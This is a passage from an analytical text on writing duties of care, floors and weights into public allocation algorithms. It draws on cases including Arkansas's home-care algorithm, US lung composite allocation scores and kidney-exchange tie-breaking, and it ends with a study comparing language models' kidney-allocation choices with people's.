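An agency can also use group membership during training and leave it out of individual decisions. Amsterdam used nationality to reweight past cases, but the finished model gave two applicants with the same 15 facts the same score, whatever their nationality. This avoids separate cut-offs, though it gives the agency less control over the result.

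Even an agency that never uses race, sex or nationality in its decisions needs data on those attributes to find out whether its system treats groups differently. Amsterdam had the data, but European data protection law prevented it from giving individual records to Lighthouse Reports, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and sent them the totals for each group.

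## Writing duties of care as constraints

A service can satisfy every limit on differences between groups and still look after everyone badly. Before writing a care constraint, the designer has to decide what the service owes each person. Scholars of the ethics of care, a branch of moral philosophy that grew out of feminist writing in the 1980s, have studied this question closely, though few of them intended their ideas to be written as formulas.

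### What care asks of an institution

The psychologist Carol Gilligan contrasted care with an approach to ethics centred on justice. In Carse's summary, the justice approach derives particular judgements from universal principles and treats impartiality as essential to morality. The care approach starts from a particular person's needs and the relationship in which they arise. An objective function is an extreme case of the justice approach, because its only information about people is a set of numbers.

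The care theorists Joan Tronto and Berenice Fisher divide care into four phases: noticing a need, taking responsibility for meeting it, doing the physical work, and finding out whether the work met the need. These phases call for attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness, respectively. Virginia Held, another care theorist, proposed seven values, including attentiveness, empathy and trustworthiness. Randall (2018), in *Values in Good Caring Relations*, objects that Held's list leaves out competence. That would be a serious gap in home care, where a kind aide who can't lift a patient safely may injure them.

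Tronto (2010), in *Creating Caring Institutions*, lists warning signs of bad institutional care, some of which fit allocation formulas well. For example, an institution may take needs as given, or give recipients no say in judging their care on the grounds that they lack expertise. In one of her examples, a frail woman refuses to move into assisted living because no home in her area would let her keep her dog. No assessment form would cover this need until somebody had talked to her. Tronto proposes a formal place for arguing about needs. Home-care workers, for instance, should, she says, have paid time to meet, compare problems and influence the rules they work under.

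Edwards (2009) argues that the most distinctive claims of care ethics are its least plausible, and that its more plausible versions add little to the principles nurses already use. This criticism matters little here, because a minimum number of hours can be defended equally well as a right or as a duty of care, and a designer doesn't need to choose between them. The useful addition from care ethics is its fourth phase, in which somebody goes back and asks the recipient whether the care met their needs.

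### Written rules and personal judgement

Suppose a home-care service reassesses its clients every year. Let h₀ be the weekly hours of care a person has now and h the weekly hours the system proposes. Four duties of care could be written as the following constraints, with limits invented for illustration.

| Duty | Rule that software can check | What still needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum service | h is at least 14 | Seeing that someone needs two aides to get out of bed |
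| Maximum wait | First visit within 14 days of applying | Judging who can't wait that long |
| Continuity | h is at least 0.9 × h₀ | Knowing that a new aide would frighten this client |
| Review before withdrawal | h is at least h₀ until a reviewer has decided | Deciding whether the cut makes sense |

The written rules deal mainly with responsibility and competence. A rule can support attentiveness and responsiveness by requiring a conversation with the client before any cut, but the conversation achieves nothing unless the person conducting it is free to change the result. Limits on waiting times also give staff an incentive to manipulate the records, a problem to address in testing.

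### Three ways to write a floor

A minimum like the one in the table is also called a floor. In the two-clinic example, suppose the health service owes clinic B at least 3 units of health a week. A nurse-day there adds 1 unit, so B needs three days and A gets the other seven. A then gains 28 units and B gains 3, for a total of 31, which is 9 below the maximum.

A hard constraint produces this rota by excluding every rota that gives B less than 3 units. A strict priority order first brings B as close to 3 units as possible, then maximises the total. A penalty subtracts p points from the total for each unit by which B falls short.

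With a penalty, moving a day from A to B loses 4 units, gains 1, and removes p points of penalty, so the score changes by p − 3. B gets nothing if p is below 3 and its full 3 units if p is above 3, and raising p further changes nothing. The floor lowers the total by the same amount, 3, for each unit guaranteed to B. Economists call this amount the constraint's shadow price. Most optimisation software can report it, so an agency that uses a hard constraint can still publish how much each guaranteed unit lowers the total.

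The table compares the three encodings, with p set at 5, when circumstances change. Each entry gives the benefits at A and B.

| Situation | Hard constraint | Strict priority | Penalty of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | 28 and 3 | 28 and 3 | 28 and 3 |
| Outbreak: a day at A adds 40 units | 280 and 3 | 280 and 3 | 400 and 0 |
| Only two nurse-days available | No solution | 0 and 2 | 0 and 2 |
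| Bad road: a day at B adds 0.1 units | No solution | 0 and 1 | 40 and 0 |

In the outbreak the penalty no longer protects B, although some people would want the nurses to go to A in that week. With the bad road, all three encodings give poor results. The hard constraint produces no rota, the penalty leaves B with no nurses, and the strict priority order uses all ten days to produce 1 unit, much as maximin would. This happens because the floor is set at an amount of health that the service can't deliver. A floor of three nurse-days would give 28 units in A and 0.3 in B. It is usually safer to guarantee something the provider controls, such as hours or visits, and to check separately whether the visits improve health.

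A floor can also fail because the designer writes it into a benefit function instead of constraining the allocation. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) describes six people sharing a cake, one of whom, Fran, gets no benefit from a slice below a minimum size. The paper calls this minimum a hard constraint but includes it only in Fran's benefit function, so an allocation can still give Fran less. Its proof shows that the total benefit is largest when the whole cake goes to Alex, who enjoys each extra slice more than the last.

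### When the floors exceed the budget

Suppose the service owes at least 12 units to clinic A and at least 3 to clinic B. Meeting each minimum takes three nurse-days, but only four are available this week. If both minimums are hard constraints, the problem has no solution. This usefully reveals the shortage, but the service still needs a rota by Monday, so the designer should agree a fallback with the service in advance.

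| Fallback | Days at A and B | Benefits at A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest total shortfall | 3 and 1 | 12 and 1 |
| Same fraction of each floor | 2 and 2 | 8 and 2 |
| B's floor first | 1 and 3 | 4 and 3 |

Minimising the total shortfall favours the clinic that is cheaper to serve, which is the pattern the floor was meant to prevent. Giving each clinic the same fraction of its minimum looks fairer, but two-thirds of a true minimum may be of little use. For example, someone who needs help getting in and out of bed isn't much better off with half of that help.

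It seems best to divide the floor for personal care by urgency. The service would cover medication, meals, toileting and getting in and out of bed for everybody before it paid for anyone's cleaning. It would also report the shortage to whoever sets the budget. Upturn's *Calculated Need Fact Sheet*, written for advocates who challenge home-care algorithms in the United States, argues that adjusting an algorithm can reduce harm but can't solve the underlying political problem that people have no right to this care. A hard floor at least makes the shortage visible, whereas a penalty can hide it inside a score.

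### Home-care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas's ARChoices programme pays for help with daily tasks such as bathing and dressing, so that disabled and elderly people can avoid moving into an institution. State nurses used to decide how many hours each person needed. In January 2016 the state's Department of Human Services switched to an algorithm, and almost half of the recipients lost services, according to the Eighth Circuit federal appeals court in a later case, *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022). Seven recipients sued the state, alleging that their hours had fallen by an average of 43% (Justia, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*).

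One recipient, Tammy Dobbs, has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair. A nurse had assigned her 56 hours of care a week, the programme's maximum. In 2016 the algorithm assigned her 32, although her condition had not improved.

An assessor still visited and asked a long list of questions. The algorithm used about 60 of the answers to sort people into categories, and each category had a fixed number of hours. For some people, scoring three instead of four on a single item meant losing dozens of hours a month. One assessor recorded that a person had no foot problems because the person was an amputee.

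The coding errors came to light only because of a lawsuit. In court, a lawyer for the recipients asked Brant Fries, whose organisation had designed the tool, to work out one plaintiff's category from her assessment. After a break, the state's lawyer admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation. The vendor had installed a version that didn't account for diabetes, and Fries later found that this had disadvantaged about 19% of recipients. He regarded this as a marginal choice between two versions and did not call it an error. The vendor accepted that it had miscoded cerebral palsy, which produced incorrect results for hundreds of people, mostly lowering their hours.

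The recipients' lawyer, Kevin De Liban, also found that the state had not projected how large the cuts would be, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). Running the algorithm on the previous year's assessments would have given an estimate before the state cut anyone's hours.

In November 2016 a federal court ruled that the state had not given recipients adequate notice, and ordered it to explain in plain terms why their benefits were falling. In May 2018 a state judge barred the algorithm until the Arkansas Department of Human Services properly adopted a rule for it. According to the department's *Court Ordered Information*, the judge did this because the original public notice hadn't described the nature and significance of the change. The department adopted an emergency rule and kept using the algorithm, so the judge held it in contempt.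 After five public hearings it adopted a permanent rule, and in October the judge lifted the ban. The state's supreme court overturned the contempt finding the following April, by five votes to two.

These rulings concerned notice and rule-making and did not set how much care a disabled person should get. Once the state had followed the procedure, it could use the same algorithm again. DREDF's *How Automated Benefits Determinations Violate Disabled People's Constitutional Due Process Rights* (2021) describes another legal argument that comes closer to setting a minimum level of care. Under this argument, cuts break disability law when they are deep enough to put people at risk of having to enter an institution.

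The ban also created a backlog. By October 2018, almost 2,400 applications were waiting and more than 2,800 recipients were overdue for their annual assessment, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. De Liban argued that nurses could have gone back to setting the hours, but an official ruled that out in an email to the state's Medicaid director.

In January 2019 the state moved to a simpler algorithm. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by lawyers for the recipients, reports that the new algorithm classified 30% of the people on the programme as ineligible for any care. Medicaid regulations already forbade the state to cut a person's benefits before a hearing if the person had appealed in time. Three recipients who appealed still lost their care for two to three months. They alleged that the state's computers were programmed to make each cut within ten days of the notice. The department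 conceded that it had cut their benefits during the appeals and called this a mistake.

The state settled in 2023 for $460,000 and, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care* (2023), agreed to continue benefits automatically during a timely appeal unless the recipient opted out. This term makes review before withdrawal a hard constraint. The earlier regulation had required much the same thing, but it couldn't protect anyone if the software that issued the cuts never checked for an appeal.

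A continuity rule would also have helped. If hours could fall by no more than 10% at each reassessment, Dobbs's cut from 56 to 32 would have taken six reassessments, leaving time to find the coding error. Fries had advised exempting existing recipients or phasing in the change, and letting staff make some adjustments to the results. By his account, Arkansas didn't follow this advice.

### Scheduling operations in a Canadian hospital

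The Arkansas algorithm replaced nurses' judgement before anyone had recorded what the nurses took into account. Bhardwaj and Faraj (2025), in *A Quality of Mercy Is Not Trained*, observed this kind of judgement while a hospital was designing an AI system to replace it in scheduling operations. The system would predict how long each operation would take and minimise wasted operating-room time. Bhardwaj and Faraj attended 23 meetings, shadowed the scheduling clerks for 82 hours and conducted 56 interviews.

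Surgeons told the developers that scheduling was a matter of following rules. "They just fill the slots," one said of the clerks, who had no part in the design. In practice, the clerks checked each request for signs that the patient wasn't ready for surgery. They knew which surgeons finished early, and which one always booked two and a half hours for operations that took at least three and a half. When they rebooked a cancelled operation, they considered the trouble the cancellation had caused the patient, such as a long journey or arrangements for childcare. The system's design treated these considerations as noise.

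The designers did include one duty of care. Emergencies often displace planned operations, so the system gave priority to patients whose operations the hospital had previously cancelled. However, it counted only cancellations on the day of surgery, so one man who had chartered a plane to reach the hospital got no priority after his operation was cancelled.

That rule is easy to repair. The hospital could count every cancellation made after it confirmed a date and record how far each patient had to travel. A clerk's sense that a patient isn't ready is harder to record. If the hospital had invited the clerks to the design meetings, it could have separated the considerations that are easy to record from those that are harder.

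The study didn't measure what happened to patients, so it doesn't show that the clerks' schedules were fairer than the system's would have been. It found that people in the hospital had conflicting priorities. A nurse manager asked whether a patient with cancer should go before one who had waited almost a year. The clerks had been settling such conflicts case by case, and the disagreement became visible only when people tried to write the priorities down.

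### Appeals and overrides

An appeal can bring in facts that the rules left out, provided the people who hear it can act on those facts. The UK's National Appeals Panel, for example, hears cases that fall outside the criteria for joining the liver transplant list.

The panel has representatives from the country's seven liver transplant centres. A patient's doctors submit the case, their own centre can't vote, and approval normally takes four votes. The patient must have a better than 50% chance of living for five years with an acceptable quality of life after a transplant. They must also have either a more than 9% chance of dying within a year without a transplant or a poor quality of life that one should improve. The panel decides ordinary cases within five working days, and centres have 12 hours to respond to the most urgent ones.

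From 2011 to 2020 the panel received 149 appeals and approved 128, or 86%. Of the 19 it declined, 12 involved cancer. Of the 118 adults approved, 95 had a transplant, 10 became too ill for one and 2 died waiting. Of those who had a transplant, 98% were alive after a year and 90% after five years. The national figures for standard first transplants in adults, excluding the most urgent cases, are about 95% and 83%. The comparison is rough, because half of the panel's transplant patients were 39 or younger, but a fifth were on ventilators at the time of surgery. Still, the results suggest that the panel did not give livers to patients who had little chance of benefiting.

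Appeals in Arkansas went very differently. At one point before the 2016 ruling, 196 people had appealed against their cuts and nine had won, most of them Legal Aid clients who relied on procedural arguments. Part of the difference is that British specialists put forward about 15 carefully chosen cases a year, while anyone in Arkansas who lost hours could appeal. The other part is that the panel's members can judge a medical case themselves, using a published standard. But in Idaho, which kept its home-care formula secret, the officials hearing appeals would reply that questioning the result was "beyond my authority and my expertise", a lawyer for the recipients told The Markup (2020).

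The success rate alone is therefore weak evidence of how well an appeals system works. Almost nobody may win because the rules are excellent or because reviewers simply defer to the computer. If almost everybody wins, the rules probably need changing. When the panel repeatedly approves patients with the same condition, such as the metabolic disease acute intermittent porphyria, that is a good reason to add the condition to the ordinary criteria.

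### When discretion brings bias back

Arkansas officials defended the algorithm partly by arguing that nurses' discretion had invited favouritism, though recipients pointed out that the state had no evidence of it. The worry is reasonable in general. Amsterdam, for instance, found a bias in its own caseworkers when it checked their decisions. Tronto describes this kind of favouritism as parochialism, or preferring the people closest to oneself. She considers it one of the two standing dangers of care, along with paternalism, which means assuming that one knows other people's needs better than they do.

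Discretion is most likely to cause unfairness when the person it helps is present but the person it disadvantages is not. A clerk who hears about a patient's chartered plane may move that patient up, and somebody who never rang the hospital then waits another week. A service can limit this by holding back a few places for exceptions, so that an override doesn't displace a particular patient. It can also record the reason for every override and compare overrides across groups.

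Even an unbiased appeals panel can create a gap if one group appeals more readily than another. Suppose a formula wrongly cuts the care hours of 100 people in each of two groups. If 40 people appeal in the first group and 10 in the second, and all the appeals succeed, 60 people in the first group and 90 in the second still have wrongly reduced care. The service has to review a random sample of unappealed cuts to find the rest.

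A service that learns of an error should correct it for everyone affected. Arkansas officials discussed by email whether people with cerebral palsy who hadn't appealed had given up their right to the lost hours, although those people had no way of knowing about the coding mistake. One official eventually wrote that compensating them "feels like the right thing to do".

### Whether care can be calculated

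Some philosophers reject the attempt to write care into a formula. In *Care Beyond Calculation*, Lofredo (2026) argues that care is a moral and relational practice that can't be reduced to calculation or optimisation, and proposes limits on the use of AI in healthcare.

A recent attempt to put a number on care supports part of this view. Chaki and colleagues had pairs of AI language models debate how to divide beds, ventilators, drugs, nursing hours and surgery slots among eight invented patients. They judged the results by several ethical standards, and their measure for care ethics was

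care score = w1 × s1 + w2 × s2 + … + w8 × s8

Here s is the fraction of the kinds of resource a patient needs that the patient receives in any amount. The weight w represents vulnerability, based on demographic characteristics, especially age and gender. In the paper's example, all eight patients need nursing and there are 80 hours to divide. Giving each patient ten hours scores the same as giving one patient 73 hours and the others one each. The score doesn't depend on whether anyone asked the patients what they needed. It is a sum of benefits with equity weights, and calling it care ethics adds nothing to it.

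The models' behaviour raises another doubt about the care score. When a model with instructions based on care ethics debated an opponent without any, its allocations averaged a care score of 0.934. The average was 0.946 when the instructions were based on equality instead. Chaki and colleagues take results like this as a sign of bias in the models, but another possible explanation is that the score doesn't measure what the texts on care ethics describe.

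Services still have reason to write down their priorities after one score has failed. When there are more patients than operating slots, someone has to wait whether or not the priorities are written down. An associate director at the Canadian hospital described deciding every day whose surgery to cancel. Patients can challenge a published rule far more easily than a clerk's habit that nobody has described. Maccaro (2026), in *Algorithmic ethics and healthcare pluralism*, distinguishes the values built into a system from the processes through which people can question those values. In her field studies in Benin, nurses assessing children with malaria often set aside imported triage apps and relied on what parents told them, on recent travel and on the season. These facts are good reasons to let nurses overrule an app, though a better app could include questions about some of them.

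Sauerbrei (2024), in *The Efficient Doctor-Patient Relationship*, replies instead that the relationship belongs inside the definition of efficiency, so a health service should spend time on it whenever that helps achieve the outcomes patients care about. This gives managers a reason to protect long appointments. But it also makes the relationship one more term in the objective, and a service could drop it for any patient whose outcomes it didn't improve. Someone who thinks a dying patient is owed company, even if it doesn't improve outcomes, would need to write that duty as a constraint.

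### Whether to rely on predictions at all

A more practical objection is to predictive optimisation, which means using forecasts of what will happen to people, usually made by machine learning, to decide how to treat them. Critics argue that a forecast can be accurate on average and still wrong about an individual, who can't disprove an event that hasn't happened. A forecast also doesn't show whether help would change the outcome. Better accuracy doesn't remove these problems. The care-management algorithm, for example, predicted spending well but illness badly.

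This objection is weaker where a choice between people unavoidably depends on the future. A surgeon who chooses which of two patients gets a liver is also making a forecast, though an unwritten one. Avoiding forecasts does not guarantee good care either. The Arkansas algorithm sorted people by their present condition, without predicting what any of them would do, and still did a great deal of harm.

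The objection is strongest when a system uses a forecast to take something away and the agency has a workable alternative. An agency can often assess present need directly, offer a cheap service to everyone, or hold a lottery among people with equal claims. An extra visit based on a wrong forecast wastes an hour of a nurse's time, but ending home care because of one may leave a person unable to get out of bed. So it is reasonable to use forecasts to find people who might need more help, but to require a human to make any decision to withdraw help, based on facts the recipient can dispute.

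Legal scholar Jennifer Oliva proposes a milder safeguard for health insurance. According to The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithms Decide Who Gets Health Care*, she wants regulators to require safety checks before insurers use AI to approve, deny or shorten care. Such checks could catch a faulty model but wouldn't give a patient the right to a hearing. Hearings will matter more from 2027, when Medicaid and the food-assistance programme SNAP will check eligibility more often. Axios reports that some of this work is going to AI instead of government staff, and that eligible people can be dropped from a programme over even a small discrepancy in reported income.

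Rules against withdrawing a service mainly protect people who already receive it. When the budget is fixed, the hours they keep cannot go to new applicants, who may need them more. In Arkansas, thousands of people were waiting for a decision by the time the judge lifted his ban. A service that makes cuts difficult therefore also needs a maximum wait for applicants and enough money to meet both commitments.

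## Choosing the weights

Floors and limits rule out the worst allocations but still leave many to choose from. A system that values several things usually chooses by adding them into one composite score, with a weight on each. If urgency counts twice as much as expected survival, a patient with one extra point of urgency ranks above an otherwise equal patient with one and a half extra points of survival, and somebody has to be able to defend that to the patient who doesn't get the organ. Data can show how a weight affects allocations, but not whether the weight is right.

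### Stated weight and actual influence

Suppose a score combines urgency and expected survival, both measured from 0 to 100:

score = 0.5 × urgency + 0.5 × survival

Urgency and survival each have a stated weight of 0.5, but urgency largely determines the order because it varies more among the patients waiting. Urgency ranges from 10 to 90, so going from the lowest to the highest adds 40 points to a score. Survival ranges only from 70 to 80, so going from the worst to the best adds 5. Paul has an urgency of 60 and the worst survival on the list, so he scores 65. Nora has an urgency of 48 and the best survival, so she scores 64, and Paul gets the organ.

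When the components vary independently, their influence can be calculated from their standard deviations, s:

variance of the score = (w1 × s1)² + (w2 × s2)²

Suppose urgency and survival are uncorrelated, each has a weight of one-half, and their standard deviations are 20 and 4. They then contribute 100 and 4 to the variance of the total score, so urgency accounts for 96% of it. Equal influence would require weights of one-sixth on urgency and five-sixths on survival. That isn't necessarily better, because a trivial difference in survival could then decide who gets the organ. A safer method is to ask people how much it matters to move from the worst value on the actual list to the best, and to set the weights from their answers. The designer then has to recheck the weights whenever the mix of patients changes.

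### The US lung score

In March 2023 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for sharing donor organs in the United States, began ranking lung patients by a composite allocation score. The old system offered lungs first to patients within 250 nautical miles of the donor hospital. Valapour, Lehr and colleagues (2022) point out in *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system* that a patient 248 miles away would come before a higher-priority patient 252 miles away. The new score has no such boundary, and distance is one of several components that earn points. The table gives the maximum points for each component, next to the average weights from a 2020 OPTN survey.

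| Component | What earns points | Weight in the 2020 survey | Maximum points in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival | Few expected days alive in the next year without a transplant | 18% | 25 |
| Survival after transplant | Many expected days alive in the five years after one | 19% | 25 |
| Candidate biology | A blood type, height or antibodies that rule out many donors | 18% | 15 |
| Childhood | Being under 18 | 22% | 20 |
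| Past donation | Having been a living organ donor | 11% | 5 |
| Placement efficiency | Being close to the donor hospital | 10% | 10 |

Being under 18 is worth four-fifths of the most that anyone can earn for urgency. No medical fact fixes that ratio.

The two survival components have equal weights but probably very unequal influence. *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* (Lyden, Valapour and colleagues, 2025) reports that, among adults waiting in 2023, the standard deviation of expected days alive was 83.5 out of 365 on the list and 99 out of about 1,826 after a transplant. If each were converted to points linearly, which simplifies the real scales, the standard deviations would be 5.7 and 1.4 points. Urgency would then move a typical patient's score about four times as far as expected survival after a transplant would.

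### Asking people to compare pairs

Alcorn (2020) describes the survey in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs*. It used an analytic hierarchy process, in which participants compared the components two at a time and said which should matter more and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). The OPTN received answers from 196 people, of whom 44% worked in transplant hospitals and 31% were patients or others on the patients' side, such as recipients' relatives. Respondents took eight minutes on average.

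The method turns these ratios into weights. Suppose someone rates urgency twice as important as biology, and biology twice as important as distance. If they also rate urgency four times as important as distance, their answers are consistent and the weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, or about 57%, 29% and 14%. If they instead rate urgency nine times as important as distance, no set of weights fits all three answers. A standard remedy is to take the geometric mean of each component's ratios, which gives 65%, 25% and 10%.

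The groups disagreed about some components. Staff at organ recovery organisations ranked past donation first, while every other group ranked it last or second to last. Asked separately to balance the two survival measures, the general public gave 36% to urgency and 64% to survival after transplant. Hospital professionals gave 56% and 44%, and the policy at the time used 67% and 33%.

The OPTN also wanted to know what weights its old policy had implied. Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, estimated them from past rankings of patients and found a weight of 81% for proximity. A weight means little unless its range is also stated, and Alcorn notes that this one compares a patient at the donor hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away. Over more realistic distances, proximity was still the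 largest factor, but its weight was far below 81%.

### Simulating six sets of weights

The survey was advisory, and the OPTN's lung committee chose the final balance after seeing simulations. Valapour and colleagues used records of patients on the list in 2018 and 2019 to compare the old rules with six versions of the score. Three versions weighted the two survival components equally, and the other three gave waiting-list survival twice the weight of the other component. They tested each balance with placement efficiency making up 10%, 15% and 20% of the score.

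| Version | Deaths on the waiting list over two years | Median distance from donor to patient, in nautical miles |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 435 | 195 |
| Equal weights, 10% on placement | 260 | 353 |
| Equal weights, 15% on placement | 269 | 283 |
| Equal weights, 20% on placement | 280 | 236 |
| Double weight on urgency, 10% on placement | 231 | 345 |
| Double weight on urgency, 15% on placement | 236 | 288 |
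| Double weight on urgency, 20% on placement | 247 | 245 |

The committee chose equal weights with 10% on placement. In the simulation, this led to 29 more deaths on the waiting list than doubling the weight on urgency, but more transplants went to people whom the model predicted would live longest afterwards. The committee could not confirm that gain from the simulation, which followed patients for only two years after surgery, when about 23% to 24% had died under every version. Accepting the extra deaths for an unconfirmed gain in later years of life can be reasonable, but it is plainly an ethical choice.

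### The blood type error

Patients with type O blood can accept only type O lungs, which can go to patients of any blood type. Type O patients therefore compete with everyone for a limited set of lungs, so the score includes points for blood type. The simulations predicted that these patients' transplant rate would rise from 1.54 per patient-year to between 1.84 and 1.93.

The simulation had overestimated how many lungs type O patients would receive. In the live system's first three months, they received 276 transplants, down from 308 in the three months before, while every other blood type gained. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network identified the cause in July 2023. *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase*, published by the Health Resources and Services Administration, the federal agency that oversees the network, explains that the simulation had not screened out incompatible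 blood types. Simulated type O patients had therefore been receiving lungs they could not have used, whereas the live system screened correctly. The error also casts some doubt on the simulated deaths and distances, since they came from the same model.

The simulation had obscured how little blood type counted in practice. Blood type was nominally worth up to 5 points out of 100, but the scale that converted blood types into points gave type O only 0.455, so the correction changed the scale.

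| Blood type | Points at launch | Points from September 27, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| O | 0.455 | 5 |
| B | 0.244 | 2.238 |
| A | 0.046 | 0.303 |
| AB | 0 | 0 |

Type O's advantage over type A grew from 0.4 to 4.7 points, although the stated maximum weight for blood type remained 5%.

Lyden and colleagues compared roughly six months on either side of the correction, adjusting for urgency, expected survival, height, antibodies and hospital. The transplant rate for type O patients rose by 29%, from 40% to 52% of the pre-correction rate for type A patients. They also estimated that if the corrected points had applied from the start, type O patients would have received about 58 more transplants and had 4.6 fewer deaths, while patients with types A and B would have had 4.8 more deaths. Total deaths would have stayed at about 105, but the correction was still worth making because it was fairer between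 blood types.

The correction also narrowed the gap between taller and shorter patients, although the points for height stayed the same. Before the correction, a patient 175 cm tall received transplants at 1.65 times the rate of one 160 cm tall, and afterwards at 1.42 times. Changing one component of a composite score changes how much all the others matter, sometimes in directions that are hard to predict.

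Overall, the new system did well in its first year. HRSA's *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent* reports that the rate at which patients died or became too sick for a transplant fell by 29%. The transplant rate rose, although simulations had predicted a slight fall. Some of this may be due to changes in the supply of lungs. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, a review of the early evidence, finds that patients with type O blood or antibodies against many donors are still at a disadvantage.

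### The 2026 change

In November 2025, the OPTN's board voted to raise the weight on placement efficiency from 10% to 15% and reduce the other weights proportionally, according to HRSA's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect*. The change was meant to shorten journeys, simplify logistics and reduce the number of lungs offered out of the official order. It took effect on May 7, 2026.

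The change increases the weight on distance by half. It slightly lowers the maximum score for urgency, from 25 points to 23.6, and the score for blood type O, from 5 to 4.7. In the earlier simulations, the same step cut the median distance by 70 nautical miles and added nine deaths on the waiting list, a difference in deaths small enough to be chance. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), a patient charity, cites later modelling presented to the lung committee in November 2025, in which the change increased deaths, particularly among patients who are hard to match. RT Magazine reports that a study from Cleveland Clinic and Case Western Reserve University also found that type O patients lose more priority when distance has more weight.

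The lung committee unanimously opposed the change, according to the Lung Transplant Foundation's *An Urgent Advocacy Update on Lung Allocation Changes*. The board used an emergency procedure that scheduled public comment after the decision. Comments closed on July 3, 2026, and the board was then due to vote on making the change permanent.

### Livers and kidneys

The OPTN intends to use composite scores for every organ and started with lungs. In summer 2024, the liver committee was still defining the components of its score and had not set any weights, while the kidney and pancreas committees were working on a joint conversion (McDermott and Balfour, 2024, *Continuous Distribution of Livers and Intestines Update, Summer 2024*).

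The liver committee planned to reverse the lung committee's order by first deciding what outcomes it wanted, such as fewer deaths or a limit on travel, and then using machine learning to search thousands of sets of weights for ones that would produce them. It would check the few remaining sets with a full simulation. In a hypothetical example from the update, 10% more weight on urgency cuts deaths by 15% but lengthens the median journey by 25%. People can judge that tradeoff much more easily than a percentage weight alone. The approach also avoids the confusion between stated weight and influence, because nobody has to guess what a weight will do. But it relies even more heavily on the simulator, and a mistake like the one over blood types would distort every option the committee saw.

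### Breaking ties in kidney exchange

Weights can also be used just to break ties between allocations that are equally good by the main objective. In kidney exchange, several sets of donor swaps often reach the largest possible number of transplants. Freedman and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a kidney exchange algorithm to align with human values*, used the public's judgements to choose among them.

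One study described patients by three features: age (30 or 70), drinking (one drink a month or five a day) and general health (no other major problems, or skin cancer in remission). These combine into eight profiles, which make 28 pairs. For each pair, 289 people chose who should get a single kidney. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) reuses the data and shows that people generally put age ahead of drinking. They preferred a young heavy drinker to an old light drinker in the same health, but could prefer the older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had skin cancer in remission.

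Freedman's team turned the choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model:

chance that people choose X over Y = score of X / (score of X + score of Y)

If 80% of people choose X over Y, X's score is four times Y's. The model finds the eight scores that best fit all the answers. The exchange program then finds the largest possible number of transplants and, among the ways of reaching it, picks the one with the highest total score. Suppose Ana could swap donors with either Ben or Carl, but not both. Either swap gives two transplants, so if Ben's profile has the higher score, Ben gets a kidney and Carl waits.

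In simulations, patients with high-scoring profiles were matched more often than under the ordinary program, and those with low-scoring profiles less often. The scores only broke ties between options with the same number of transplants, so they could not reduce that number in any round of matching. But the tie-break still matters, because an old, heavy-drinking patient who has had cancer can lose every tie.

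The scores also measure how many people favor one patient over another, not how strongly they do. If 99% of people think X is slightly more deserving than Y, X's score is 99 times Y's. The size of that gap matters when the program adds scores up. It ranks a pair of patients scoring 1 and 0.05 above a pair scoring 0.4 each, even though nobody was asked to compare pairs.

### Letting stakeholders' models vote

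The food-donation project WeBuildAI, described by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues in 2019, kept each person's judgements separate. The Pittsburgh charity 412 Food Rescue sends volunteers to carry surplus food from donors to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. Its staff had to choose which organisation got each delivery, weighing need against the length of the drive.

The researchers recruited a small group of donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff. Each participant compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in features such as distance, local poverty, size and time since the last donation. A program learned a model of each participant's choices. Participants could also write their own rules by assigning points to features. They then chose whichever of the two models represented them better.

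When a donation arrives, every model ranks the possible recipients and the system combines the rankings by Borda count, which gives points for each place. With three recipients, first place earns 2 points, second earns 1 and third earns none. Suppose three models rank them A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A gets 6 points, B 7 and C 2. B wins, although most models put A first, because no model puts B last. Staff see the top recommendations and make the final choice.

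Lee's team ran the system on past donations and compared its recommendations with the staff's decisions. The system would have sent more food to organisations in poorer areas with less access to food, without longer drives. Building the models also revealed inconsistencies in how the staff made decisions. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether people would have been better fed.

### Language models' choices

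Surveys take time, so a designer might ask a language model instead. Dickerson and colleagues gave kidney dilemmas from earlier studies to nine models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, three versions of Gemini, two of DeepSeek, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3. All date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models may choose differently. The people in the earlier studies had no specified medical training, according to a Penn State article on the work (Fetzer, 2026).

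The models mostly agreed with people when one patient was better placed in every respect, but diverged from them when some features favored one patient and some the other. Each model answered Freedman's 28 comparisons 30 times. Many models put light drinking ahead of youth, while people put youth first. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of the patients' health or drinking. In other dilemmas, the models gave more weight than people did to the years a patient would gain, and less to how long the patient had waited.

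The models' answers also understated how much people disagree. In 14 dilemmas about age, drinking and dependants, 17.3% of people's answers went against the majority. Each model answered the set 60 times, and at most 6.2% of its answers went against its own usual choice. When given the option of flipping a coin instead of choosing, people often took it, but the models rarely did. An allocation rule should be consistent, since two identical patients should get the same answer, but consistent answers make a question look settled even when people are divided on it.

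Training helped the language models match people's choices. The researchers took 40 decisions from each of 132 people, trained four smaller models on the first 30, and tested them on the last 10. The best, Qwen-3-14B, improved from 58.0% to 76.7% correct, but a decision tree, a simple model that anyone can inspect, reached 77.6% on the same data. The trained models still flipped coins at the wrong times and missed more than three-quarters of the cases in which people had flipped one. A community's weights can be learned from the survey answers, and the language model adds little.

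### Prejudice, framing and averages

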